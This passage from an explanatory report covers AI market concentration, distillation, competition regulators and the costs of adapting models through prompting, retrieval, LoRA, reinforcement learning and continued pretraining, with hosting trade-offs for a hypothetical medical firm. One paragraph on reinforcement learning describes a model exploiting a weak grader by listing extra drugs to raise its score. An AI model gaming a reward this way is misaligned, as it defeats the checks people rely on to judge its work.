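Since then, revenue and compute spending have grown at roughly the same pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, to an annual rate of $105 billion. Compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Costs alone have not yet forced leading developers out of the market, but that could change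 quickly if revenue growth slowed while their spending commitments remained.

Korinek and Vipra also ask whether one firm could come to dominate the market, as happened with search engines and social networks. They think network effects, the usual cause, are weak here because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Users' conversations supply training data but are not the main reason models improve. Habit matters more, since people used to one assistant are slow to try another.

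Their most original worry is an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with a better model can use it to speed up research and so build the next model sooner than its rivals. There is now some evidence that models do speed up their developers' research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Tadepalli accepts the acceleration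 but argues that AI's share of it falls from 80% to under half after counting the extra compute that Anthropic bought for its researchers.

Concentration depends on whether one developer pulls away, though, and none has. OpenAI sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 of OpenAI's base models predicted unseen text from the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, just as METR was finding that Anthropic's research had accelerated. If several developers have such a loop, the gap may widen between them and everyone else rather than between first and second place.

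Vertical integration can also lead to concentration. A company that owns chips, data or popular software can buy or partner with a developer and then treat competing developers worse. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was building rival models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to stifle OpenAI. OpenAI has since found other suppliers, which has reduced that danger. Integration can also lower prices, because a single company does not add a separate profit margin at every stage.

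### Falling prices and changes of leader

One objection to the argument from scale is that customers have been getting more for less. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months after releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. At the time, they wrote, leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Competition still pushes prices down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026.

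But prices are no longer close to running costs, at least at Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on computing to serve customers. A developer must charge more than its running costs to pay for research, so this gap does not prove that Anthropic has monopoly power. But a firm that could run an equally good model without paying for the research could undercut Anthropic by a wide margin. Cheap imitation is therefore a bigger threat to the leading developers than a small price cut by one of them.

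The lead has changed hands often. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in LMSYS, a public ranking based on people's comparisons of two models' answers rather than on a fixed test. The top two models were only 37 points apart, so people would prefer the first about 55% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The lead in revenue also changed. At the end of 2023, products using OpenAI's technology, including Microsoft's, had 69% of the generative AI market. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ahead, with revenue reportedly at an annual rate of $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

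This is good evidence against a single permanent winner, but weaker evidence that outsiders can enter the market. Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI, was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and was already fourth in the 2024 ranking. xAI had Elon Musk's money and data from the social network X. Even when a few very rich developers compete fiercely, downstream firms can still have only a few suppliers to choose from.

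### Algorithms that need less compute

Kaplan's statement seems to conflict with this, because if some of the best models in the world need less than 10^26 FLOP, hundreds of companies could pay for the final training run. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

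Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of ability. A method that cuts the requirement to a third turns a $174 million run into a $58 million one. Newcomers gain if everyone has the method, but if only its inventor has it, the inventor can train an equally good model for a third of the price or spend the same money on a better one.

The inventors now mostly keep their methods secret. Developers used to publish their network designs fairly freely but stopped after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to Korinek and Vipra. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he cannot see their data. If Davidson is right that many methods are useful only in large runs, even a published method may not help a small developer much. Kaplan's figure is therefore a price for a company that already knows what Anthropic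 knows, and is little help in estimating what another company would spend to find out.

Secrets leak because researchers change employers and rivals can study any model whose weights are open. Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers usually have to hire people from the leading developers at a premium. That is expensive, but probably much cheaper than repeating several years of experiments. A better algorithm probably gives a real but temporary advantage, which fits how often the leading developer changes.

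### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the finished model. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind the strong model, because the answers already contain much of what that model learned.

Training a student model on another model's output can be cheap. In November 2024 OpenAI charged about $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so a billion tokens would have cost $10,000. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on them takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $730 of chip time at the prices above. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on some 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model, R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming without going through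 the costly reinforcement learning used to train R1.

Distillation has limits. The student needs a capable base model, which somebody has to pay for. It learns best what the collected answers cover, so a student trained on mathematics may still be poor at reading a patient's history. It also tends to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. And since the teacher has to exist first, distillation helps firms catch up much more than it helps them take the lead.

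OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. The medical firm should check those terms before it uses a hosted model to write any of its 150 million tokens of training data. A leading developer can also cut off suspicious accounts or hide its model's intermediate reasoning, but it can't sell answers to millions of customers and keep every answer out of training sets.

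Distillation is probably the strongest objection to the argument from scale, because it directly threatens the leader's income. If followers can offer nearly the same model within months, the leader has only those months to earn back what it spent on research. That could spread the market among more developers. It could also make leaders keep their best models for themselves, or leave too little profit to justify the next research budget.

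### What competition authorities have concluded

Competition authorities took up these questions early, while the market was still small. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission pointed to uneven control over data, talent and computing power. The following January it opened an inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority named three risks in 2024:

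- Firms that control essential inputs could restrict access to them.
- Companies that are already strong in consumer or business markets could use that strength to distort the market for models.
- Partnerships among the main players could extend their dominance.

In July 2024 the two authorities joined the US Department of Justice and the European Union's competition commissioner in a statement with much the same concerns.

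The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was also cautious in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024), considering it too early to say how competition in generative AI would develop. It saw possible risks in barriers to obtaining good data and computing power, and in links between companies at different stages of the supply chain. It advised authorities to monitor the market and cooperate with one another.

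The authorities were warning about what might happen and had not found that anyone had broken the law. Their concern about access to compute has held up, since firms now secure it through contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Merger law may cover fewer deals than the authorities would like. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, gaining much of what a takeover would have given it without buying the company.

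### Four ways the market could develop

Gahntz (2026) sets out four scenarios in *Who Wins AI?* rather than predicting a single outcome. The scenarios differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital a competitive model requires.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Main winners besides chip and compute suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application developers and distributors |
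| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure owners, with an opening for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Firms with proprietary data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few leading developers and large technology companies |

Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four. Anthropic, for example, has made $895 billion of commitments, and suppliers have a claim on much of that money even if Anthropic's customers leave.

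A final training run already takes fairly little capital, but the research behind it takes a great deal, and a company that wants to lead has to match that research budget. Brent Crude AI and Big AI are therefore the closest fits for today's leading models. The frequent changes of leader favour Brent Crude AI, while Anthropic's wide margin over its running costs favours Big AI. Investors seem to be betting on Big AI, the only one of the four that Gahntz thinks would justify the valuations of the leading developers. Tully reported that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

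A firm that only has to follow the leaders faces a much lower barrier, and distillation lowers it further. Something like Specialized Frontiers could therefore arrive for the medical firm while a few developers still dominate general models. The firm's advantage would be its medical data and its knowledge of hospitals, which it could take to another base model. It would lose much of that freedom if it signed a long contract with a minimum spend, or built its software around features that only one developer offers.

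## Choosing a way to adapt a model

One pass of fine-tuning would cost the medical firm only about $109 in chip time, so computing costs rule out few ways of adapting the model. The firm's choice depends more on what data it has, how it can check the results and how often it will have to repeat the work.

The cheapest methods, instructions and retrieval, change only the model's input text. Adapters, full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and continued pretraining require the firm to train weights, and doing that well takes more data or more testing.

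### Instructions in the prompt

A firm that makes a product usually puts its own text ahead of the user's request. This text can describe the job, set rules for the answer and show a few good examples. The weights stay the same, but the model predicts different words because it is continuing a different text. To write the instructions, the firm needs only a few examples and some test questions with known answers to check whether a new wording helps.

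Writing instructions for the model is the right place to start, because a firm can change them in minutes and many products need nothing more. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Just over half of the deployed agents in its survey had instructions of under 500 tokens. Some had more than 10,000, mostly in products for outside customers, which needed many rules.

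Long instructions cost money when the model processes them again with every request. Suppose the medical firm's 100 million tokens a day are 50,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each. Adding 2,000 tokens of instructions to each request would double the work and raise the chip bill from $24 to $48 a day. Within five days, the firm would have spent more on the extra instructions than a pass of fine-tuning would cost. A server can avoid most of this expense by storing its calculations for the instructions and reusing them.

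Instructions are reaching their limit when each correction causes a new mistake, which Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* compares to whack-a-mole. A new version of the model can also break instructions that worked with the old one, so some of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running alongside new ones.

### Retrieval of documents

With retrieval, the firm's software looks up relevant passages in a set of documents and adds them to the prompt. It first divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar numbers. The firm needs accurate, up-to-date documents but no example answers.

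In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) recommends retrieval for information that changes or is too large to put into the weights. For the medical firm, that includes dosing guidelines and each hospital's list of approved drugs. When a recommended dose changes, the firm replaces one document. A model that had learned the old dose in training would need more training and might still give the old dose afterwards. Retrieval also lets the product show a doctor where an answer came from.

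When retrieval fails, the user sees a fluent wrong answer. Either the search missed the right passage or the model misread it, and the firm can tell which only if it records the passages the search returned. If the right passage was missing, the firm should fix the search, because training the model would not help.

Sometimes a model has the right information but still cannot use it. C3 AI, a business software company, uses its own programming system, which does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, a model passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding tests. Tools and agents raised the best general models to about 60%, but each response then took around two minutes. Lorica reports these results, but they come from C3 AI, which offers a fine-tuned model as the remedy. They still suggest moving on from retrieval when a model lacks a skill rather than a fact.

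### How LoRA works

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of requests and good answers. The medical firm might pair discharge letters with summaries that doctors have approved. The model would learn what to include, how to phrase it and which format to use. An adapter lets it learn this without changing any of the base model's weights.

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby and colleagues (2019) inserted small trainable modules between the layers of BERT. They came within 0.4% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks while adding only 3.6% more parameters per task. But the modules added steps to every request, which slowed the model down. In *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), Hu and colleagues (2021) removed that delay by placing the trainable parameters alongside the existing weights. *LoRA Without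 Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes LoRA as the leading method of its kind.

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. A weight matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers, Wx. If it has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, it contains about 67 million weights. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA.

Here A has r rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and r columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts. At rank 16, A and B together have 262,144 numbers, 0.4% as many as W has.

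Training then goes as follows:

1. The engineer freezes W, fills A with small random numbers and fills B with zeros. BA is therefore zero, and the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model.
2. As each token passes through the layer, A reduces its 8,192 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into 8,192 output numbers. The layer multiplies these by α/r and adds them to Wx.
3. The training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the right answer and adjusts only A and B.
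4. At the end, the engineer saves A and B as a small file, or adds their product to W permanently so that the layer has no extra work to do.

The adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can use all 8,192. LoRA relies on the useful change being fairly simple, which is plausible when the base model already has most of the abilities the task needs.

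LoRA also reduces computation. In full training, a third of the operations are used to calculate how each weight should change. LoRA skips that calculation for W and does a much smaller one for A and B. For a matrix with N inputs and N outputs, the work per token falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6Nr multiply-and-add steps. With N = 8,192 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many steps as full training. The medical firm's single pass would take 29 chip-hours instead of 44 and cost $73 instead of $109.

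### Memory, and many adapters on one server

LoRA saves far more memory than computation. In a common setup, full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for running averages of past gradients. LoRA needs 16 bytes only for each adapter parameter, plus two bytes for each frozen weight.

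Dettmers and colleagues (2023) reduced the memory requirement further in *QLoRA* by storing each frozen weight in four bits, or half a byte. They fine-tuned a model of 65 billion parameters on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. The chip has to convert the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, so fine-tuning usually takes longer.

The table assumes that the medical firm's base model has the same layer sizes as Llama 3.1 70B. A rank-16 adapter on every weight matrix in its layers would have about 207 million numbers.

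| Memory for 70 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | 4-bit LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 140 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Everything else that training must store for the weights | 980 GB | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Total | 1,120 GB | 143 GB | 38 GB |
| Fewest chips with 80 GB each | 14 | 2 | 1 |

All three methods also need memory for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text and the number of examples that the chips process at once. The firm would therefore want more than the minimum number of chips. It could still rent the hardware for LoRA by the hour from almost any cloud company, while full fine-tuning needs at least two closely linked eight-chip servers.

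Small adapters also save memory when the models are in use. Suppose 100 hospitals each want a version of the product that follows their own writing style. A hundred fully fine-tuned models would take up 14,000 GB and fill 175 chips. One base model with 100 adapters takes about 181 GB and fits on three. The server can handle requests from several hospitals together, because Wx is the same calculation for all of them. It then adds each hospital's own correction, BAx. Programs such as vLLM already do this. If one hospital leaves, the firm can delete that hospital's adapter without changing the others.

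### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It used one public dataset of instructions and another of reasoning problems, tried ranks from 1 to 512, and measured how well the models predicted the text. High-rank adapters improved at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had no capacity left for new information.

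One condition for the match was that the adapter cover all the layers, especially the large matrices outside the attention step, which hold most of the parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the other matrices, although Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention matrices.

The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. A firm that reuses its settings from full fine-tuning could therefore wrongly conclude that LoRA does not work. LoRA also did worse in some tests when each adjustment drew on a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not help. But both methods did best with small batches, so this may matter little in practice.

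The amount of data sets a firmer limit. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research in which networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of new information per token. The medical firm's 150 million tokens would contain at most 150 million bits. A rank-16 adapter with 207 million parameters could hold about 414 million bits, so it should be large enough. This estimate is cautious because a model can learn the patterns in a dataset without memorising all of it.

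The same adapter would be almost 500 times too small for the 200 billion tokens that a large publisher might use. This fits an earlier finding in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) that LoRA lagged behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets.

The evidence for LoRA is fairly strong for a dataset like the medical firm's, but most of it comes from measuring prediction error, and a model can get better at predicting text without writing better summaries for doctors. Thinking Machines Lab also has a financial interest in LoRA, since it sells a fine-tuning service that uses it. But others can check the work, because Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat it with open tools.

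Full fine-tuning uses the same kind of data as LoRA and makes sense when there is too much data for an adapter to learn. It can also suit a firm that needs only one version of the model and already has the hardware. The medical firm has no obvious reason to choose it.

Both methods can improve one ability while weakening others. Lorica reports that when Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, tried fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, its models got better at the target tasks and worse at other things. The medical firm would miss this if it tested only summaries. It should also test abilities it did not train, such as arithmetic and following instructions, and check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

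The training method can also affect performance. MIT researchers developed a method in which expert examples guide the model as it learns from its own answers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 42.9% on a test of tool use before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% with the new method.

Fine-tuning works best on narrow tasks that a product repeats many times. Fireworks AI, another company that sells fine-tuning, tested how well models send customers' requests to the right department. Its fine-tuned Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters was right 81% of the time, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini Flash and 61% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The fine-tuned models were also at least 2.5 times as fast. Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku are small models, so the test does not show that fine-tuning would beat the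 best closed models. But speed alone can be a good enough reason to fine-tune. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had trained their models' weights.

### Reinforcement learning on the firm's own tasks

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. For this, the firm needs realistic tasks, a safe copy of the software that the model will use and, above all, a reliable grader. It can train all the weights or only an adapter.

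This method suits work that is easier to check than to do. A programmer's tests can show whether code runs correctly. The medical firm could use it to train a model to extract drugs and doses from letters, because a program can compare the result with a verified record. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a summary leaves out something a surgeon would want to know. If doctors can say which of two summaries is better but cannot write a scoring rule, the firm can use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on those comparisons.

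The grader usually has to be automatic because there are too many attempts for a person to grade. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab had a model make 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 attempts in total. A doctor grading that many attempts at one a minute would need more than 5,000 hours.

The model learns little from each attempt, because a single score carries roughly one bit of information however long the answer is. The 320,000 attempts supply about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, and in the lab's mathematics tests adapters of that size did as well as full fine-tuning. A firm that uses reinforcement learning can therefore keep its adapters very small, but it has to pay for many attempts.

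If the score never changes, the tasks may be too hard, because a model that never succeeds has no good attempts to learn from. It is worse if the score rises but the experts see no improvement, which probably means the model is exploiting a weakness in the grader. For example, if the grader rewarded the medical firm's model for every correct drug but didn't penalize wrong ones, the model could score well by listing as many drugs as possible.

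### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training with text from a particular field. As in that stage, nobody has to write questions or answers. A firm normally mixes in general text to help the model keep its other abilities. Lorica recommends this method when a company's advantage lies in knowledge or working methods that public data covers poorly.

Continued pretraining takes a lot of text. In an early example, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) used more than 540 billion legal tokens to adapt two models, of 54 billion and 141 billion parameters. Thomson Reuters used 200 billion tokens for its Thomson model, selected from a pool of 19 trillion, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*. The company started from an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and followed the continued pretraining with preference training and reinforcement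 learning.

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues put the chip cost of the final training run at under $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, outside partners and experiments. Most of this paid for research and engineering that Thomson Reuters can reuse. The company could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and decades of carefully organised material.

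The average score across 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0% for the Qwen model to 78.5% for Thomson. Just over half of that rise came from two benchmarks, political neutrality and long documents, on which Qwen had done badly. The average on legal tasks rose from 73.3% to 78.4%. These figures combine the effects of all the training stages, so they do not show how much continued pretraining contributed.

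Chen and colleagues tested for lost abilities throughout training. They report mild forgetting only in coding, where the score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. But the factuality score in their results also fell, from 76.2% to 73.7%, which a firm in medicine or law would have to take seriously.

Thomson Reuters claims that training its model, Thomson, brought gains that a general model would not get from access to the right content alone. The legal benchmarks support this to some extent, since all the models had the same tools. A blind test with expert judges is weaker evidence, because Thomson could search the company's licensed databases while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could search only the web. The experts preferred Thomson in 57% of legal conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33%, but retrieval may explain much of the difference.

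Lorica reports that even after this effort, Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the model work in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and various smaller models handle the rest. Thomson mainly reviews large collections of documents, such as the contracts in a merger.

### What adaptation would cost the medical firm

The next table estimates costs for the firm's base model at the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour. For reinforcement learning, it assumes a LoRA adapter and 320,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each. For continued pretraining, it assumes a dataset the size of Thomson's.

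| Method | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA at rank 16 | 150 million | 4.2 × 10^19 | 29 | $73 |
| Full fine-tuning | 150 million | 6.3 × 10^19 | 44 | $109 |
| Reinforcement learning | 640 million | 2.7 × 10^20 | 187 | $467 |
| Continued pretraining | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 58,000 | $146,000 |

The actual cost of reinforcement learning would probably be several times higher, because chips are less efficient when they generate text. The firm might find the $146,000 for continued pretraining, but that option is out of reach because it has less than a thousandth of the text needed.

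Assuming a single pass is also too optimistic for fine-tuning. Ten trial runs with three passes each would cost about $2,200 with LoRA or $3,300 with full fine-tuning. If doctors spent 100 hours checking examples and results at $100 an hour, their work would cost $10,000. For the medical firm, LoRA's saving of $1,100 in chip time matters less than its lower memory needs and the ability to keep many adapters.

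Published examples on smaller models also show how much preparation can add to the cost. Together AI's *How to train your own Jev for $17* gives a ready-made recipe for a classifier of 4 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling 2 Small did the preparation itself when it fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own errors. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), and the fine-tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower. If models can do this reliably, fine-tuning will need fewer specialists, though a medical firm would still need doctors to decide what counts as a good answer.

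### How many firms fine-tune

Recent surveys suggest that roughly a quarter to two-fifths of teams building AI products fine-tune models. A survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel received 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Of those who answered the question about adapting models, 80% used prompting, 49% retrieval, 26% fine-tuning and 22% reinforcement learning. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 57% said their organisations did not fine-tune, so at most 43% did.

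The drop in fine-tuning from 41% in Amplify Partners' 2025 survey may not reflect a real decline. The share using retrieval also fell, from 70% to 49%, and it seems unlikely that so many teams gave up both. The surveys had different respondents and may have worded their questions differently. Yaron (2026) cautions in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* that the results describe only the people who answered. Most of them were already building with AI, so fine-tuning is probably less common among ordinary companies.

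*Measuring Agents in Production* used interviews to study 20 deployed agents in depth. Fourteen used models without further training, five used supervised fine-tuning (three of them only for certain clients), and one used reinforcement learning. These results make the 22% in the 2026 survey look high, and some respondents may have used the term "fine-tuning" loosely.

Two of the teams that did no training said existing models were already good enough. Others said fine-tuning took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever the base model changed. Many were also content to pay for the most capable models, because even an expensive model cost little compared with the time of the doctors or engineers it was helping.

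### Which developers offer fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced an expansion of the service. According to Tessl, OpenAI's advice to companies a year later compared a standard model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned before. In July it shut out customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new fine-tuned models.

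Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the last days of the fine-tuning service will have little more than a week to use the resulting model, unless OpenAI agrees to sell the customer dedicated capacity.

Services for training open models are growing. Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters. Customers write the training procedure, and Tinker runs it on the company's chips. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, and Gradient Flow counts more than 25 start-ups working on reinforcement learning for other companies. Customers can also adapt some closed models. Amazon's Nova Forge,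 for example, lets companies such as Reddit train from versions of its Nova models.

The medical firm will probably have to train more than once, whichever service it uses. A LoRA adapter works only with the weights it was trained to adjust, so each new base model needs a new adapter and new tests. C3 AI has already repeated its process through five generations of models. The medical firm can reuse its 150 million tokens and its test questions with each new model, which makes them a better investment than any single adapter. With an open model it can also choose when to switch, whereas OpenAI's customers have to move by a date that OpenAI sets.

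## Choosing between hosted access and downloadable weights

At 100 million tokens a day, the medical firm would probably pay a hosting company less than it would spend running its own chips around the clock. Control is a better reason to choose downloadable weights, since a developer cannot change or take back a copy that the firm already has. Customers of a closed model lack this protection. In June 2026, a US government order cut off Anthropic's customers from two new models overnight, for nearly three weeks.

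### Three forms of access

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and the firm sends requests through an API, either to the developer or to a cloud company that resells the model. With open weights, the firm can pay a host to run the model or run it on chips it owns or rents.

| | Closed model through an API | Open weights on a host's servers | Open weights on the firm's own or rented chips |
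|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model? | The developer | The firm, though the host controls how the model runs | The firm |
| Who can inspect the weights? | The developer | Anyone, but the firm must trust the host to run the same version | The firm |
| Who sets the price? | The developer or a reseller | The host, in competition with other hosts | The chip supplier, usually by the hour |
| Who can withdraw the model? | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | The host, but the firm can take the weights elsewhere | Nobody can recall the firm's copy, though a supplier can end a chip rental |

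A firm that downloads a model's weights has a fixed copy on which it can repeat the same tests a year later. This is more useful than being able to inspect the weights, because nobody can read 70 billion numbers and see whether the model will misstate a dose. If another company hosts the model, it may run a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, so the firm's contract should name the exact version and the number of bits per weight.

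Open models also come with different licences. Xu and colleagues contrast DeepSeek-R1's short, permissive MIT licence with the licence Meta wrote for Llama 3.1, which sets its own conditions for adapting and redistributing the model.

Developers that sell hosting for their own open models price it differently. Alibaba charges by capacity and time for dedicated chips to run Qwen3-32B, while IBM charges by usage for some of its Granite models. A customer who dislikes the price can take the same weights to another host.

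A developer can stop publishing weights for new models, though it can't recall those it has already published. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and an API. A firm that built on Llama still has its model but may have to look elsewhere for a successor. OpenAI did the opposite in August 2025, adding the open gpt-oss models to its closed ones.

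### The break-even volume

A host usually charges by the token, while a firm that rents chips pays for every hour, busy or not. The volume at which the two cost the same is

break-even tokens per day = daily cost of the chips ÷ host's price per token.

Two chips can barely hold the firm's model and leave little room for intermediate results, so four are a more realistic minimum. At $2.50 an hour each, four chips cost $240 a day. Eight chips cost $480 a day and are enough to run a second copy, which keeps the hospitals' service running if one server fails.

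A host's computing costs about $0.24 per million tokens if the chips stay busy. A host that charged 6.8 times the computing cost of serving customers, as Anthropic does, would charge about $1.65. Hosts of open models probably charge less, because any competitor can offer the same weights. The other prices in the table are round figures that cover a wide range of possible quotes.

| Price per million tokens | Host's daily bill for 100 million tokens | Break-even with four chips | Break-even with eight chips |
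|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50 | 480 million a day | 960 million a day |
| $1.00 | $100 | 240 million | 480 million |
| $1.65 | $165 | 145 million | 291 million |
| $5.00 | $500 | 48 million | 96 million |
| $10.00 | $1,000 | 24 million | 48 million |

At $1.65, the host costs $75 a day less than renting four chips. At $5, renting four chips would save the firm $260 a day, but an engineer who spends part of each day looking after them could easily cost that much. Renting eight chips would save only $20 a day at that price, before paying the engineer.

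The host has an advantage because it can fill its chips with many customers' requests. At the efficiency assumed for the training estimates, four chips could process almost a billion tokens a day. Generating text is less efficient, but the medical firm's own chips would still be idle much of the time. If the firm insists on dedicated chips, the host loses this advantage because it must charge for the idle hours too.

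The answer also changes if the work can wait. If the firm summarises discharge letters overnight and switches the chips off afterwards, 100 million tokens would take about 19 chip-hours and cost $49, even at half the assumed efficiency. A host would have to charge less than $0.49 per million tokens to be cheaper.

A comparison with a closed model needs more care, because two models can divide the same letter into different numbers of tokens, and one may write a longer answer or need more attempts. The firm should compare the total cost, including staff time, of a summary that its doctors accept.

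Managers disagree about which kind of model is cheaper overall. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey and two foundations, cited by Xu and colleagues, 60% of technology decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI, but 48% preferred closed tools because they brought results sooner. The survey collected opinions rather than measuring costs. Both views can be right if closed tools are quicker to get started with and open ones are cheaper to keep using.

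### How far open models trail closed ones

By the summer of 2026, the best open models were close to the best closed ones but did not quite match them. Xu and colleagues cite independent tests of two open models on a combined index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, scored near OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at some of GPT-5.5's effort settings. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, scored near GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but by then Anthropic had already released the more capable Claude Fable 5.

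The gap between closed models and those with downloadable weights varies by task, and the strongest closed models kept a lead in some of the comparisons. Even a small gap matters a lot to a company selling a programming agent, because its customers want the best model available, but it matters much less for a task that last year's models already did well.

The gap between open and closed models is probably wider for the medical firm, because the leading open models tend to be much too large to run on four chips. Llama 3.1 70B, the most downloaded model of the size the firm wants, dates from July 2024. Fine-tuning can narrow the gap on a specific task, as Fireworks AI's test of routing customer requests suggested. The firm can measure the remaining gap by running its own test questions on a fine-tuned open model and on the best closed one.

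### How firms lose access

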